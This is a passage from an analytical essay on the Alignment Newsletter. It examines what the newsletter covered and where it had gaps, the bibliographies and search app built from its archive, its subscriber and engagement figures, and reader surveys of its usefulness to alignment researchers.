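Issue 149 covered "Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes", by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues. Shah explained the paper with the example of a robot that passes a pedestrian on the wrong side, instead of giving the definition from topology. Under that definition, two paths f and g with the same start and end belong to the same homotopy class if there is a continuous family of paths H(s), from H(0) = f to H(1) = g, that all keep the same ends and avoid the obstacle. Paths to the left and right of a person belong to different classes, because any continuous family connecting them has to run into the person at some value of s between 0 and 1.

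Shah replaced the definition with the word "nudge", which he used for both the robot's path and its training. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, nudges the network's parameters, which probably only nudges the path. Fine-tuning is therefore likely to fail when the new task is in a different class from the old one.

In the example the obstacle is a person, but in the paper it can be any behaviour with a low enough reward. Shah acknowledged this difference with the word "roughly", but readers needed the paper to learn how low the reward had to be, or how to tell which class a task belonged to. He reported significantly faster fine-tuning in several robotics experiments but gave no figures. Forum readers could understand the idea from his summary, but they could not judge how well Cao, Kwon and colleagues had tested it.

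In the accompanying opinion, Shah questioned whether a gradual change in a network's parameters must produce a gradual change in the robot's path. This seemed plausible to him for small networks but less so for large ones trained on varied data. A large network might evaluate paths on both sides of the pedestrian and then select one, so a small change to its weights could switch the path to the other side without passing through weights that cause a collision. His objection moved the discussion from robots to the large, general systems that most concerned alignment readers.

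But Shah did not say what it meant for alignment. The only explicit connection is the heading above the entry, "Learning human intent". Readers could have drawn opposite conclusions. If small changes can reverse a large network's behaviour, developers may find it easier to train away bad behaviour, but they may also lose good behaviour more easily. In issue 129, by contrast, the contributor Nicholas had explained why a purely statistical result might matter for safety.

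### What the archive left thin

The next entry in issue 149, on "Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past", shows a limit of the format. Shah wrote the paper with David Lindner and others about inferring people's preferences from their surroundings. For instance, an AI that finds an unbroken vase on a table can infer that somebody cared about keeping it intact. An earlier algorithm, RLSP, did this by considering every possible past, which worked only in small environments whose rules and relevant features the programmers supplied. The new version, Deep RLSP, learns the features and simulates the most likely pasts. Given a single snapshot of a simulated robot balancing on one leg, it learned to imitate the balancing, though imperfectly.

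Shah called the results promising but gave no separate opinion. This fit his view that opinions on one's own work are worth less, but it left readers with only an author's account of the paper. Another contributor could have given an independent view, as Shah had done for Nicholas, but most had stopped writing by then. Readers could not have inferred much from the missing opinion, because two other entries in the issue also had none. Shah did not always withhold his opinion on work he was involved in. In issue 94, he summarized a post about interviews with optimistic AI researchers and wrote that its conclusions seemed right to him "As one of the people interviewed".

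Agent foundations is a larger gap. Shah admitted in 2019 that he often skipped it, and the sample supports this. Under that heading, issue 13 has two bare links, one to a paper on forecasting and one to a post on logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts that one could in principle work out). Issue 94 has one, to a post by Jessica Taylor on logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if a mathematical fact, such as the output of an agent's own program, were different.

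Shah did summarize some theoretical writing in issue 13 under other headings. One piece was Scott Garrabrant's argument that alignment needs mathematicians because strong optimization makes very unlikely outcomes likely. For example, the largest of a million draws from a normal distribution will almost certainly be at least four standard deviations above the mean, although a single draw almost never would be. Shah also summarized a research agenda by Vadim Kosoy, who wanted to define alignment through regret bounds, which limit how far an agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour. Shah thought this level of rigour would take longer than the time available, and said that this basic disagreement made the agenda hard for him to evaluate. He wrote of a post by Abram Demski on what an AI should learn from people, "I disagree with the post but most likely I don't understand it."

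An academic who read issue 13 would therefore have learned why some forum writers wanted a mathematical theory of agents, but would have seen very little of it. Shah's candour at least gave readers reason not to put too much weight on his opinions of the theory.

### The bibliography and the app

Other people soon used the archive as a source of data. Jess Riedel, who had asked in a comment on issue 13 where to find older issues, published *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* with Deibel in December 2020. It presented a bibliography of research on the safety of "transformative AI", and Shah reported it in issue 130. Riedel and Deibel named the newsletter, and especially its spreadsheet, as one of five good sources of articles and summaries. They wanted to help donors assess research organizations and to provide a basis for later reviews of the field.

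Their test of relevance was stricter than Shah's. He included work that might be useful to an alignment researcher, while they included only work whose authors were motivated by the safety of transformative AI. They excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written without that motivation. The paper on homotopy classes might well have failed this test.

In the bibliography, Riedel and Deibel tried to include almost every paper, book and report that safety organizations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. They collected about 570 other items less systematically. Of the bibliography's 358 web items, 161 were forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. Riedel and Deibel described the selection of web items as pretty random, so these counts don't measure how important forum posts were.

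Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical items that the safety organizations produced in formats meant for review in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a fall they could not explain. When they included blog posts, the total rose from 125 to 161. They warned that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. Google Scholar also doesn't count citations to forum posts, so their lists of the most cited work could not compare posts with papers.

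Ozzie Gooen wrote *AI Safety Papers*, an app from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, in a few weeks in 2021. It made the bibliography easier to search. It worked somewhat like Google Scholar but included blog posts as well as papers and showed newsletter summaries beside the works. In issue 162, Shah recommended it as an alternative to his spreadsheet and said he believed it contained every article from the newsletter up to a certain date. This is hard to reconcile with the launch page's description of the app as including only papers valuable to AI safety, since many of the newsletter's machine-learning papers had little to do with safety.

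The app gave readers the summaries without the opinions. When it launched, Shah asked Gooen to add a link from each summary to the original issue, so that people could find the opinions and the context. Some summaries needed that context because they referred to "the previous summary". He also asked Gooen to change the label "Shah blurb", because other people had written some of the summaries. Gooen agreed to change the label and said he would consider the links.

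One early user thought the summaries were great, because Google Scholar rarely offers commentary on a paper, but could not think of a reason to use the app. Another planned to recommend it to newcomers and was glad it included Alignment Forum posts. The app's data stopped at December 2020, and a later commenter asked for papers from the next couple of years. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had expected updates every several months, depending on interest.

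### The archive and the size of the literature

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) assembled a much larger collection for *Understanding AI alignment research*. It held 707 alignment papers from arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 420 items from the newsletter, along with blogs, books, interviews and wiki pages. They found that the yearly number of articles on arXiv and the Forum had grown from fewer than 20 to more than 400.

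Kirchner and colleagues extracted summaries from the newsletter's public spreadsheet and matched them with the original articles. Their total of 420 probably includes only the summaries they could match, since it looks too small to include every one. Issues 13, 94, 149 and 162 together contain at least 26 summaries, an average of more than six each. Even at half that rate, the 171 issues that Shah had released by early 2022 would have contained more than 550. The 420 summaries amount to about 15 per cent of the papers and posts, which is probably a minimum for the newsletter's coverage.

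The 707 papers are not an independent measure of the newsletter's coverage either. Kirchner and colleagues began with Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, which had used the newsletter as a source. They then added papers from two other bibliographies, papers mentioned in the newsletter and papers they had found themselves. A paper Shah noticed was therefore more likely to be in the dataset, so any estimate of the share he covered would be too high. But this is good evidence that other researchers used the archive, since both Riedel and Deibel's bibliography and the dataset relied on it to find academic work.

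To see how the field divided up, Kirchner and colleagues took the title and abstract of each paper, or the title and first few paragraphs of each forum post. They used SPECTER, a language model for scientific documents, to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. The standard k-means algorithm then sorted the texts into five clusters by assigning each to the nearest cluster centre, recalculating the centres and repeating. The team chose a name for each cluster by looking at who had written most in it, then checked the name against the cluster's most common words.

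| Cluster | Size | Subject | Where most of the work appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained with rewards | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Political, economic and ethical questions | Alignment Forum |
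| Value alignment | 670 | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | Alignment Forum |

The boundaries between the groups are partly a matter of judgement, since the team chose to use five. The sizes are best read as proportions, because they add up to 3,201, while the team's own list has only 2,845 items from the two sources. Still, theory mostly appeared on the Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, with a gradual transition between them.

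The largest cluster, with about 31 per cent of the total, was alignment foundations, which included the work Shah had admitted to skipping. The newsletter therefore covered the forums' biggest subject least well. Counting articles exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some forum posts are very short and a few people wrote a large share of the articles. Stuart Armstrong alone had 154 in this cluster. But an academic who used the newsletter as a guide to the forums would still have had a distorted picture of what people there were working on.

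Shah was better placed to connect some of the other clusters. The four most prolific authors in agent alignment, Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, were all Berkeley professors, and two of them advised his dissertation. Shah was among the five most prolific authors in value alignment, where most of the work appeared on the Forum. He might have carried ideas between these groups through papers, posts and conversations even without a newsletter, so its contribution is hard to isolate.

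The size of the academic literature depends heavily on what counts as alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their dataset dropped sharply after 2019, and suspected that they had missed recent ones. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from other papers that the alignment papers cited. Given one of each, it ranked the alignment paper higher about 75 per cent of the time. They ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added 4,621 papers that scored above their threshold. This changed the balance from three forum posts for every paper to more than two papers for every post. A classifier of that quality makes many mistakes, but the newsletter clearly covered a much smaller share of academic work if one counts everything relevant to alignment, not only what alignment researchers had already noticed.

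Later projects have had the same difficulty counting posts and papers together. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* introduced a newer database of papers, whose creator was still working out how to include LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and related blogs. That work started from a dataset that has the same name as the one from Kirchner and colleagues and is probably descended from it.

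The most thorough recent study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. Because safety researchers often publish new work as preprints and blog posts, the study added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Both sides of the comparison still consist of papers, so the results cannot show how far forum writers and academics read one another.

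Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method is more relevant here than their results. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously its authors engaged with the other field's positions and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, even though the fields shared several research problems, such as transparency and weak governance. Two groups can evidently work on the same subjects without discussing each other's work, so finding forum topics in academic papers would not show that the newsletter, or anything else, had brought them there. A much better test would be to score alignment papers for their engagement with forum posts, and posts for their engagement with papers, before and after Shah covered them.

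## How many people read it: subscriber and forum figures

On 5 April 2019, almost a year after the launch, the newsletter had 889 email subscribers. By April 2021 it had 2,443. Shah reported both figures himself. A wiki entry on the EA Forum lists over 2,600 subscribers as of May 2022. But the entry's edit history shows that a wiki editor added this figure on 29 December 2021, removed the reference to Shah and cited nothing in its place. Later edits changed only the date, so the figure is for December 2021, and its source is unclear.

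The list grew by about 17 people a week in the first year and 15 a week over the next two. If the last figure is right, growth then slowed to four to seven a week during 2021, when issues also came out less often. The AI Safety Newsletter from the Center for AI Safety had over 23,000 subscribers in 2026, about nine times as many, although by then far more people were interested in the subject.

### Where subscribers came from

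In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah listed every week in which more than 25 people joined and explained the increase where he could.

| Between issues | New subscribers | Shah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 139 | The launch announcement |
| 3 and 4 | 90 | Probably still the announcement |
| 14 and 15 | 77 | None (he had forgotten) |
| 16 and 17 | 112 | A tweet by Miles Brundage about his favourite newsletters |
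| 17 and 18 | 29 | A post on Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's promotion of issue 13 |
| 18 and 19 | 37 | Continuing effects of the previous two weeks |
| 30 and 31 | 36 | Rosie Campbell's blog post |

Of the 889 people, 520 (58 per cent) signed up in these seven weeks. Most of the sources Shah could identify were in or close to the alignment community. He had announced the newsletter on LessWrong, and Slate Star Codex was a blog with many of the same readers. Campbell worked with Shah at CHAI, but her post, *Ai Newsletters*, also recommended newsletters on AI capabilities, China and European policy, so it may have attracted people with other interests. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, probably had the most mixed audience, and his tweet brought in more people than anything else after the launch.

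Shah traced none of the increases to a machine-learning conference or a university mailing list. But he could not explain where 77 of the new subscribers came from, and about 367 others joined in ordinary weeks, at about eight a week. An academic who heard about the newsletter from a colleague would most likely be in one of those two groups. From 2019 to 2021, all the growth came in ordinary weeks, at nearly twice the earlier rate.

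Apart from the launch announcement, Shah had not tried to publicize the newsletter. He thought it was technical and "insider-y", and doubted that people who found it through publicity would get much from it. In 2019 he asked readers whether he should promote it to AI researchers, but two years later he reported no push for publicity. Any academics on the list had therefore mostly found it without his help.

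### Who the subscribers were

Shah did not know who most of the 889 subscribers were. He estimated that even if most technical safety researchers and most people working on AI strategy and policy had subscribed, they would account for only 100 to 200, leaving about 700 to 800 others. Most of the later growth must also have come from outside the field as it stood in 2019, or from newcomers to it.

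He guessed that some of the rest were interested in AI safety without working on it full time. Others might be technical researchers who cared about fairness, bias or explaining AI decisions, and he had met a few who were interested in the newsletter. Non-technical researchers might also be reading it to learn what AI could do and how technical people thought about safety.

One reader tried to explain the number of subscribers with a survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. About 2,500 people answered the survey each year. The reader assumed that they were between 10 and 70 per cent of the movement, and settled on a total of about 10,000. About 16 per cent of respondents considered AI risk a top priority. If half of those were thinking about a career in it, roughly 1,000 people would have a reason to subscribe.

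This estimate looks close to 889, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Using the reader's own range for the size of the movement, the result ranges from about 290 to 2,000. Shah found the estimate roughly plausible, although from his own experience he would have said that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field. If the reader was right, the newsletter could have reached its size with hardly any academics from outside the community.

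Better evidence comes from 25 subscribers whom Shah picked at random and looked up. He had met eight of them and heard of two more. The table gives his categories, using "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The last two columns give the 95 per cent confidence interval for each category's share of all subscribers and the corresponding number of people.

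| Category | In sample of 25 | 95% interval | Out of 889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 | 9–45% | 80–400 |
| Could not easily be found | 5 | 7–41% | 60–360 |
| Existential risk community | 4 | 5–36% | 40–320 |
| Students | 3 | 3–31% | 20–280 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 | 3–31% | 20–280 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 | 1–26% | 10–230 |
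| People involved with AI startups | 2 | 1–26% | 10–230 |

The intervals are wide because the sample was only 25 people. If 9 per cent of subscribers had been researchers with no public interest in existential risk, Shah would have found six or more of them in about one sample out of 40. If 45 per cent had been, he would have found six or fewer about as rarely. These researchers could therefore have been anything from a small minority to almost half the list.

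Still, the low end of that range is about 80 people, which would be a substantial outside readership for a newsletter that did not advertise. This is the best evidence that the newsletter could carry forum ideas to academics. The sample size weakens it, and so do Shah's categories, since a "researcher" need not be a machine-learning researcher and someone with no public interest in existential risk may have had a private one. The five people he couldn't find could also belong in any of the other rows.

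Shah said he was most struck by how hard it was to work out why people he didn't already know had subscribed. Signing up takes a few seconds, and about half of subscribers did not open a typical issue. Even those who read every issue may never have used it in their own work.

### Opens and clicks

In 2019, just over 50 per cent of subscribers opened a typical issue, and between 10 and 15 per cent clicked on a link in it. Shah understood these rates to be very high for a mailing list, though he suspected that shopping lists, which have a reason to send as many emails as possible, lowered the average. By 2021, the open rate had fallen to about 39 per cent and the click rate to about 4 per cent.

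| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| People opening an issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| People clicking on a link | about 90–130 | about 100 |
| Clickers as a share of openers | 20–30% | about 10% |

As the list grew by over 1,500 subscribers, the number of people opening each issue doubled, but the number who clicked through to any of the original papers or posts stayed about the same or fell slightly.

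Shah was not too worried, because he expected some people to lose interest over time without unsubscribing. He thought a lack of publicity had also lowered the open rate, since new subscribers are probably more likely to open emails. He also attributed the drop in clicks to his fuller summaries, which gave readers less need of the original, and to each issue having fewer items that might interest them.

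The open rate fell by about a fifth but the click rate fell by at least 60 per cent, so fading interest can't be the full explanation. If people had stopped reading, the two rates should have fallen by similar proportions, unless many subscribers were opening the emails and closing them at once, which Shah thought some did. The change in the newsletter itself is a more natural explanation. But the summaries got longer at the same time as the list of items got shorter, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

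The 2019 figures also count against one of Shah's theories, that the subscribers he couldn't place ignored the summaries and used the newsletter only to find interesting papers. Shah himself did not find this plausible, and if many people had used it that way, more than a fifth to a third of those who opened an issue should have clicked on a link. In both years, most readers probably didn't go beyond Shah's summary of a given paper, so they depended on him for what was in it.

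These rates are approximate. Mailing services usually count an open when the reader's email program loads a tiny hidden image, so open rates miss people who block images and include people who delete the message a second later. Early in the pandemic, Shah's open rate alternated between less than 20 per cent and more than 40 per cent, never in between, and he had no idea why. Hundreds of subscribers are unlikely to have skipped every other issue together, so the problem was probably in the measurement. The cause might be the newsletter's new design, introduced in March 2020, combined with Gmail cutting off long messages, which can stop the hidden image from loading. Clicks are more reliable, but they leave out anyone who read a summary and then searched for the paper by name.

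### Points and comments on the forums

The email figures leave out people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter, read it in Mandarin, or listened to it as a podcast. One podcast app shows 18 followers for Shah's audio edition, but most listeners probably used other apps. The forums publish votes and comments, but not reader numbers.

In a November 2025 copy of Shah's LessWrong index, the 173 issues have between 8 and 70 points each, with a median of 19. These totals are a poor measure of readership because votes from established members count for more, so a handful of people can produce 19 points. Totals also differ between sites. Issue 28, for example, has 11 points on LessWrong and six on the Alignment Forum.

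Judging by the scores, forum readers seem on the whole to have been most enthusiastic about subjects they already discussed among themselves. Issue 13, which LessWrong's editors promoted, has the most points. Five others have more than 50: the issues on Stuart Russell's book, mesa-optimization (in which a trained model itself searches for ways to reach an objective), Cartesian frames, and the claim that this is the most important century, and the one that apologized for the long hiatus. Issues named after ordinary machine-learning papers usually scored lower. One on a method for learning from fewer labelled images has 15 points. There are exceptions, such as an issue on theories of why larger models perform better, which has 46.

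The newsletter drew few comments, with a median of one per issue and none on 81 of the 173 issues. In 2019 Shah complained of a "striking lack of comments" and said he got one on the newsletter's content about every three or four weeks. This is consistent with the record, in which only 18 of the first 52 issues have any comments. Later issues averaged three comments each, excluding issue 80, compared with 1.3 in the first year. Some of these comments are Shah's own replies.

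Shah wondered whether readers commented little because they treated the newsletter as a reading list. They might also have been silent because he was right, but then he worried that he was only telling them what they already believed. He thought he was most likely telling them things they had not known but agreed with as soon as they read them, and he suspected that people do not learn much that way.

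A reader who had commented a few times gave more practical reasons. Email subscribers would never see a comment on the forum, and forum readers who did see it might not care about the paper. Shah also avoided strong criticism, so there was seldom anything that urgently needed correcting. The reader suggested giving each important paper its own post on the Alignment Forum, with Shah's summary and opinion, so people could discuss it there. Shah expected few others to comment on such posts but thought the idea was worth trying.

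Academic papers were harder to discuss than forum posts, which weakened the newsletter as a link. A new forum post had its own page where people could argue with the author, but a paper often had only a few paragraphs in the middle of an issue, and anyone who wanted to discuss it had to do so under a list of unrelated work.

### The argument under issue 80

Issue 80 has 95 comments, 18 per cent of all the comments on the series. It was a special issue about four conversations that AI Impacts, a research group, held with people fairly optimistic about AI safety: Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, the researcher Adam Gleave and Shah himself. Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90 per cent, even without further work by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. He expected problems to show up in advance, and he thought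 machine-learning researchers would fix them because nobody wants an AI that works against its users.

Much of the argument was about those researchers. One commenter doubted that they would solve problems properly, citing image generators that made convincing pictures but left out whole categories of image. The commenter said researchers took a while to notice and then applied patches that never fully worked. Shah replied that people tolerate patches when little is at stake, and that he would be more impressed by a case that had done real harm. Hospitals, for instance, had not yet had a disaster with a badly specified objective, he said. The commenter then cited a study of an algorithm whose badly specified objective had misdirected extra care for many patients. Shah conceded the example and revised his view of what would alarm the field. He now thought it would take both a belief that human-level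 AI was near and a system that caused harm "deliberately", knowing that people did not want it.

Others asked whether there would be any time for warnings. One imagined a company spending a billion dollars on an automated search for better neural networks and stumbling on human-level AI. Shah answered that designs almost as good should be easier to find, so a cheaper search would have found them first. Another commenter compared AI companies with energy companies, which had played down warnings about the climate. Shah thought the comparison failed because climate change poses little personal threat to energy executives, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone.

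People also argued at length about the title's claim that "AI risk" might be solved. A commenter objected that the four optimists had discussed only accidents with technical causes, not misuse or philosophical mistakes. Shah said that most people understood "AI risk" in that narrower sense. On the EA Forum, a reader complained that the title seemed like advice to longtermists to care less, when a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe called for far more work.

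A set of interviews and Shah's own forecast started the liveliest discussion in the newsletter's history. It was about how machine-learning researchers would behave, and it took place on a site that few of them read. Issues about new academic papers rarely drew more than a few comments.

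## What readers said: surveys and comments

Most readers never commented on the newsletter, so Shah had to ask them what they thought. He asked publicly in 2019 and ran a survey in 2021. In 2022 other people surveyed alignment researchers and newcomers about the resources and tools they used.

### Shah's 2021 survey

Shah launched the survey in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* and expected the compulsory questions to take two minutes. He got 66 responses, including at least one duplicate that he left in. The newsletter had 2,443 subscribers at the time, so under 3 per cent responded. Based on the names some respondents gave, Shah judged that people in the field had been quite a bit more likely to respond than the typical reader.

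Respondents rated the newsletter as a whole and five parts or uses of it. The possible answers were "Useless", "Meh", "Fairly useful", "Keep doing this" and "This is amazing!", which Shah converted to numbers from one to five.

| What respondents rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
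| Long summaries (a whole issue on one topic) | 3.88 |

A high overall score was likely because three of the five possible answers are favourable and people who found the newsletter useless had probably stopped reading it. The order of the parts is more informative, but the bottom four are within 0.14 of one another, and differences that small mean little with 66 responses.

Shah explained that readers could rate the newsletter higher than any of its parts because each reader needed only one or two good reasons to subscribe. If half the readers gave the summaries a five and the opinions a three, and the other half did the reverse, each part would average four, but everyone might still give the newsletter a five. Gratitude may also have raised the newsletter's rating, since many respondents worked in the same small field as Shah.

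Respondents rated the regular summaries about a third of a point higher than the opinions, although Shah had considered the opinions more important. This may be because so many respondents were in the field and could judge the papers themselves. A forum reader with no training in machine learning might have needed Shah's opinion of a paper more.

The low score for long summaries surprised Shah, because readers had told him, unprompted, that they especially liked them. People who love a feature are more likely to mention it than indifferent people, so the praise had probably misled him. His 2019 judgement of the newsletter's value calls for the same caution, because it relied heavily on readers' thanks. After seeing the score, he planned to write fewer long summaries. When a reader objected, he said he would still write one for a subject like biological anchors, but perhaps something shorter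 for infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it cannot assign exact probabilities.

The survey also asked what people valued about the newsletter. By far the most common answer was that it helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. This is the best direct evidence that the newsletter brought academic papers to forum readers, because someone who singles out work from outside the Forum presumably follows the Forum already. The evidence isn't conclusive, since articles from elsewhere include blog posts and company announcements as well as papers, and Shah did not report how many people gave this answer.

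These readers seem to have kept up mainly by reading the summaries. They rated the newsletter much higher for its summaries than as a source of things to read, and only about 4 per cent of subscribers clicked on a link in an average issue. One or two respondents wanted Shah to add links to interesting papers that he had no time to summarize. He had done this in early issues but stopped because nobody seemed to click on them. A commenter suggested presenting such a list as a request for summaries and publishing any good ones that readers sent in. Shah thought this might be worth trying.

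Readers spent about five and a half hours in total on the survey, at an estimated five minutes per response, and Shah thought it was a close call whether the results were worth the time. One result was that he explained his editorial policy in issue 149, because a couple of respondents had asked him to.

### Filan's survey of alignment resources

Daniel Filan runs AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. In June and July 2022 he surveyed people about AXRP and other resources that summarize, discuss or propose alignment research. He got many other people to promote the survey so that respondents would not realize it was his, which might have changed what they wrote about AXRP. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped him shape and publicize the survey.

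Respondents selected the resources they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated how useful each was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). They also said how likely they would be to recommend each one to a newcomer and to a paid alignment researcher. Filan received 139 entries with information about the respondent, but a fault in the survey spoiled the results of anyone who went back and changed a rating. Only 99 entries had usable ratings.

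Filan multiplied each resource's average rating by the number of people who had used it and called the result total usefulness. A resource could score well by helping a few people a lot or many people a little. The table shows totals for some of the leading resources. The groups overlap. "At most" marks a resource that fell below the scores Filan listed.

| Resource | All respondents | Trying to enter the field | Spending time on technical alignment problems | Paid for technical alignment research |
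|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 167 | 95 | 37 | at most 19 |
| *Superintelligence* (book) | 166 | 64 | 48 | 23 |
| Talks by alignment researchers | 134 | 72 | 47 | 26 |
| Robert Miles's videos | 131 | 67 | at most 29 | at most 19 |
| Alignment Newsletter | 117 | 76 | 42 | at most 19 |
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 107 | at most 50 | 45 | 28 |
| AXRP | 59 | 37 | 20 | 22 |

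The newsletter came second among people trying to enter the field but outside the top five among paid researchers. Paid researchers nevertheless rated it higher on average than people trying to enter the field did. They gave it 3.2, second only to AI Safety Camp (3.7), a programme that mostly helps junior researchers get started, and about level with conversations (3.1). People who spent time on technical problems gave it 2.6, and the average for all respondents was 2.5 or lower. The standard error on the paid researchers' rating was 0.4, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the pattern makes sense for a newsletter that Shah wrote for specialists.

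A commenter calculated that few of those specialists had read the newsletter. If the total was at most 19 and the average was 3.2, no more than six of the 30 paid researchers in Filan's survey had spent half an hour on it. The same calculation gave 16 of the 51 people who worked on technical problems. The commenter thought these shares were pretty low for a newsletter mainly meant to keep such people up to date. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah had written that nearly everyone in the field was reading it.

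The true shares were probably somewhat higher. Filan's counts of 30 and 51 seem to include people whose ratings he could not use, since he also counted 109 people interested in alignment research but had usable ratings from only 99. If unusable ratings were equally common in every group, the newsletter had reached up to 28 per cent of the paid researchers and about 44 per cent of the people working on technical problems. Conversations at conferences had reached only about nine paid researchers, so the newsletter's figure of six is better than it looks. The timing also hurt the newsletter, because the survey began during a hiatus of more than five months and some recent arrivals may never have received an issue.

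The newsletter had reached at least 46 of the 99 people with usable ratings. Paid researchers were probably less likely than the others to have read it.

When Filan asked paid researchers what they would recommend to their peers, the newsletter scored 3.0, meaning a 60 to 80 per cent chance of recommending it. It tied with the ML Safety Newsletter, behind AXRP (3.3) and conversations with researchers (3.7). For newcomers, both paid researchers and people trying to enter the field preferred the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals and Robert Miles's videos, and neither group put the newsletter among its top recommendations. An academic curious about alignment would also have been a newcomer, so people who knew the newsletter would probably have suggested something else first.

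Filan warned against firm conclusions, because some kinds of people are more likely to take a survey and his questions were somewhat vague. A resource that a few people used and loved might still not be useful to others. He later preferred to ask whether people had learned something from a resource, as well as whether they liked it. Whether they had learned something would have been a good question for the newsletter's readers, since Shah suspected that many agreed with him without learning much.

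### How researchers kept up with the literature

In March 2022 a team from AI Safety Camp announced another survey in *A Survey of Tool Use and Workflows in Alignment Research*. They planned to build software for alignment researchers, wanted to hear from "established or prospective" ones, and received 22 responses. None of the 15 questions was directly about how people found new papers, but many answers were about the problem the newsletter was meant to solve.

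The team put "too many papers/posts to read" at the top of its list of frustrations. Respondents found it hard to identify relevant papers and keep track of new research, and thought the signal-to-noise ratio was getting worse. Quicker summaries would have helped. One respondent liked having relevant information "surfaced in a timely way" and being able to search a curated collection. The newsletter and its spreadsheet fit this description, though the respondent mentioned neither. One interviewee wanted a tool that could identify what was new in a paper compared with others they had read. Shah had used much the same test to decide what to include in the newsletter.

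Another respondent wanted to know whether anyone had already thought about the same thing "but with different names for everything", and expected that knowing would save a lot of time. A researcher who reads both forum posts and academic papers is especially likely to have this problem. Shah could sometimes help, as in his entry on Jesse Clifton's forum post.

Respondents disagreed somewhat about whether better access to the literature would do much good. In the comments, one admitted to skipping most of the Alignment Forum and following a few people they knew. Another suspected that alignment might depend more on understanding the half-formed ideas of a few good thinkers than on tools for digesting a large literature. When the team asked where people got their insights, the most common answer was talking to others, followed by reading.

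The order of these answers is unreliable. Only 22 people responded, some questions were optional, and the team used the language model GPT-3 to extract key points from the written answers. The newsletter had also not come out for about two months when the survey opened, which may have made it harder for its readers to keep up.

### Comments on the 2019 retrospective

Shah ended *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* with a list of questions for his readers, starting with what value they got from the newsletter. They could answer in an anonymous three-minute survey, but he preferred public comments because other people could build on them.

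The strongest endorsement came from the reader who had suggested giving each important paper its own post on the Alignment Forum. This reader valued being kept up to date on all the research in the field and did not know how they would find all the relevant new "papers and posts" if the newsletter disappeared. They knew the Forum well enough to propose changes to it, so any papers they found through the newsletter would be a clear case of academic work reaching a forum reader. They also mentioned posts, so even people who used the Forum may have needed help keeping up with the forums' own output.

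Another reader found the newsletter "extremely helpful" for keeping up with alignment research and singled out the section on other progress in AI. Shah used that section for general machine learning, which readers were unlikely to see discussed on the Forum. A third reader, a self-described layperson, did not understand the papers deeply but liked to compare the views in them with Shah's. This reader got the most from entries that used analogies or models they understood better than alignment.

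Several people used the newsletter more casually. One browsed it on LessWrong without subscribing and hoped to return to the archive if they became more involved in AI research a few years later. Another, who seems to have helped run LessWrong, read it sporadically and wanted a yearly or quarterly summary of the most important papers. As a substitute, Shah suggested finding the most interesting papers in someone else's annual review of the alignment literature, then looking up his summaries in the spreadsheet. This would also give the reader a second view of what mattered, and might lead them to theoretical work that Shah had not summarized.

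The person who browsed on LessWrong wondered whether serious readers mostly subscribed by email while casual ones came across the newsletter on the forum. Shah replied that many email subscribers skimmed it too. He expected skimmers to far outnumber careful readers, so a few comments from skimmers did not show that careful readers were rare. He said he had not thought much about the skimmers because he doubted he was adding much value for them.

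A second-year college student was using the newsletter to learn the field's language, looking up anything in a summary that they did not understand, and had begun to build up useful knowledge. Shah had suggested, as one of his less plausible theories, that some people subscribed to feel part of an elite group that understood the jargon. The student laughed at this and wrote that it might describe them at this point. They had little time to study the newsletter during term, but even skimming it reminded them how interesting the field was.

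Shah also asked whether he was underestimating the risk of an information cascade. One commenter thought the risk was very low because Shah clearly separated his opinions from the authors' claims and people in this community were unusually alert to the danger. The commenter suggested having two contributors publish different opinions on the same paper, as Nicholas and Shah later did in issue 129.

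Shah agreed that the community's alertness helped. He was less sure that separating his opinions from the summaries did, because journalists also write under their own names and many readers still believe them uncritically. He worried most about researchers reading outside their own areas, who were also the people for whom the newsletter was most useful as a link. A specialist in the theory of agents who read a summary of a robotics paper could see which views were Shah's, but might not know enough to disagree with them.

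### Academics outside the alignment community

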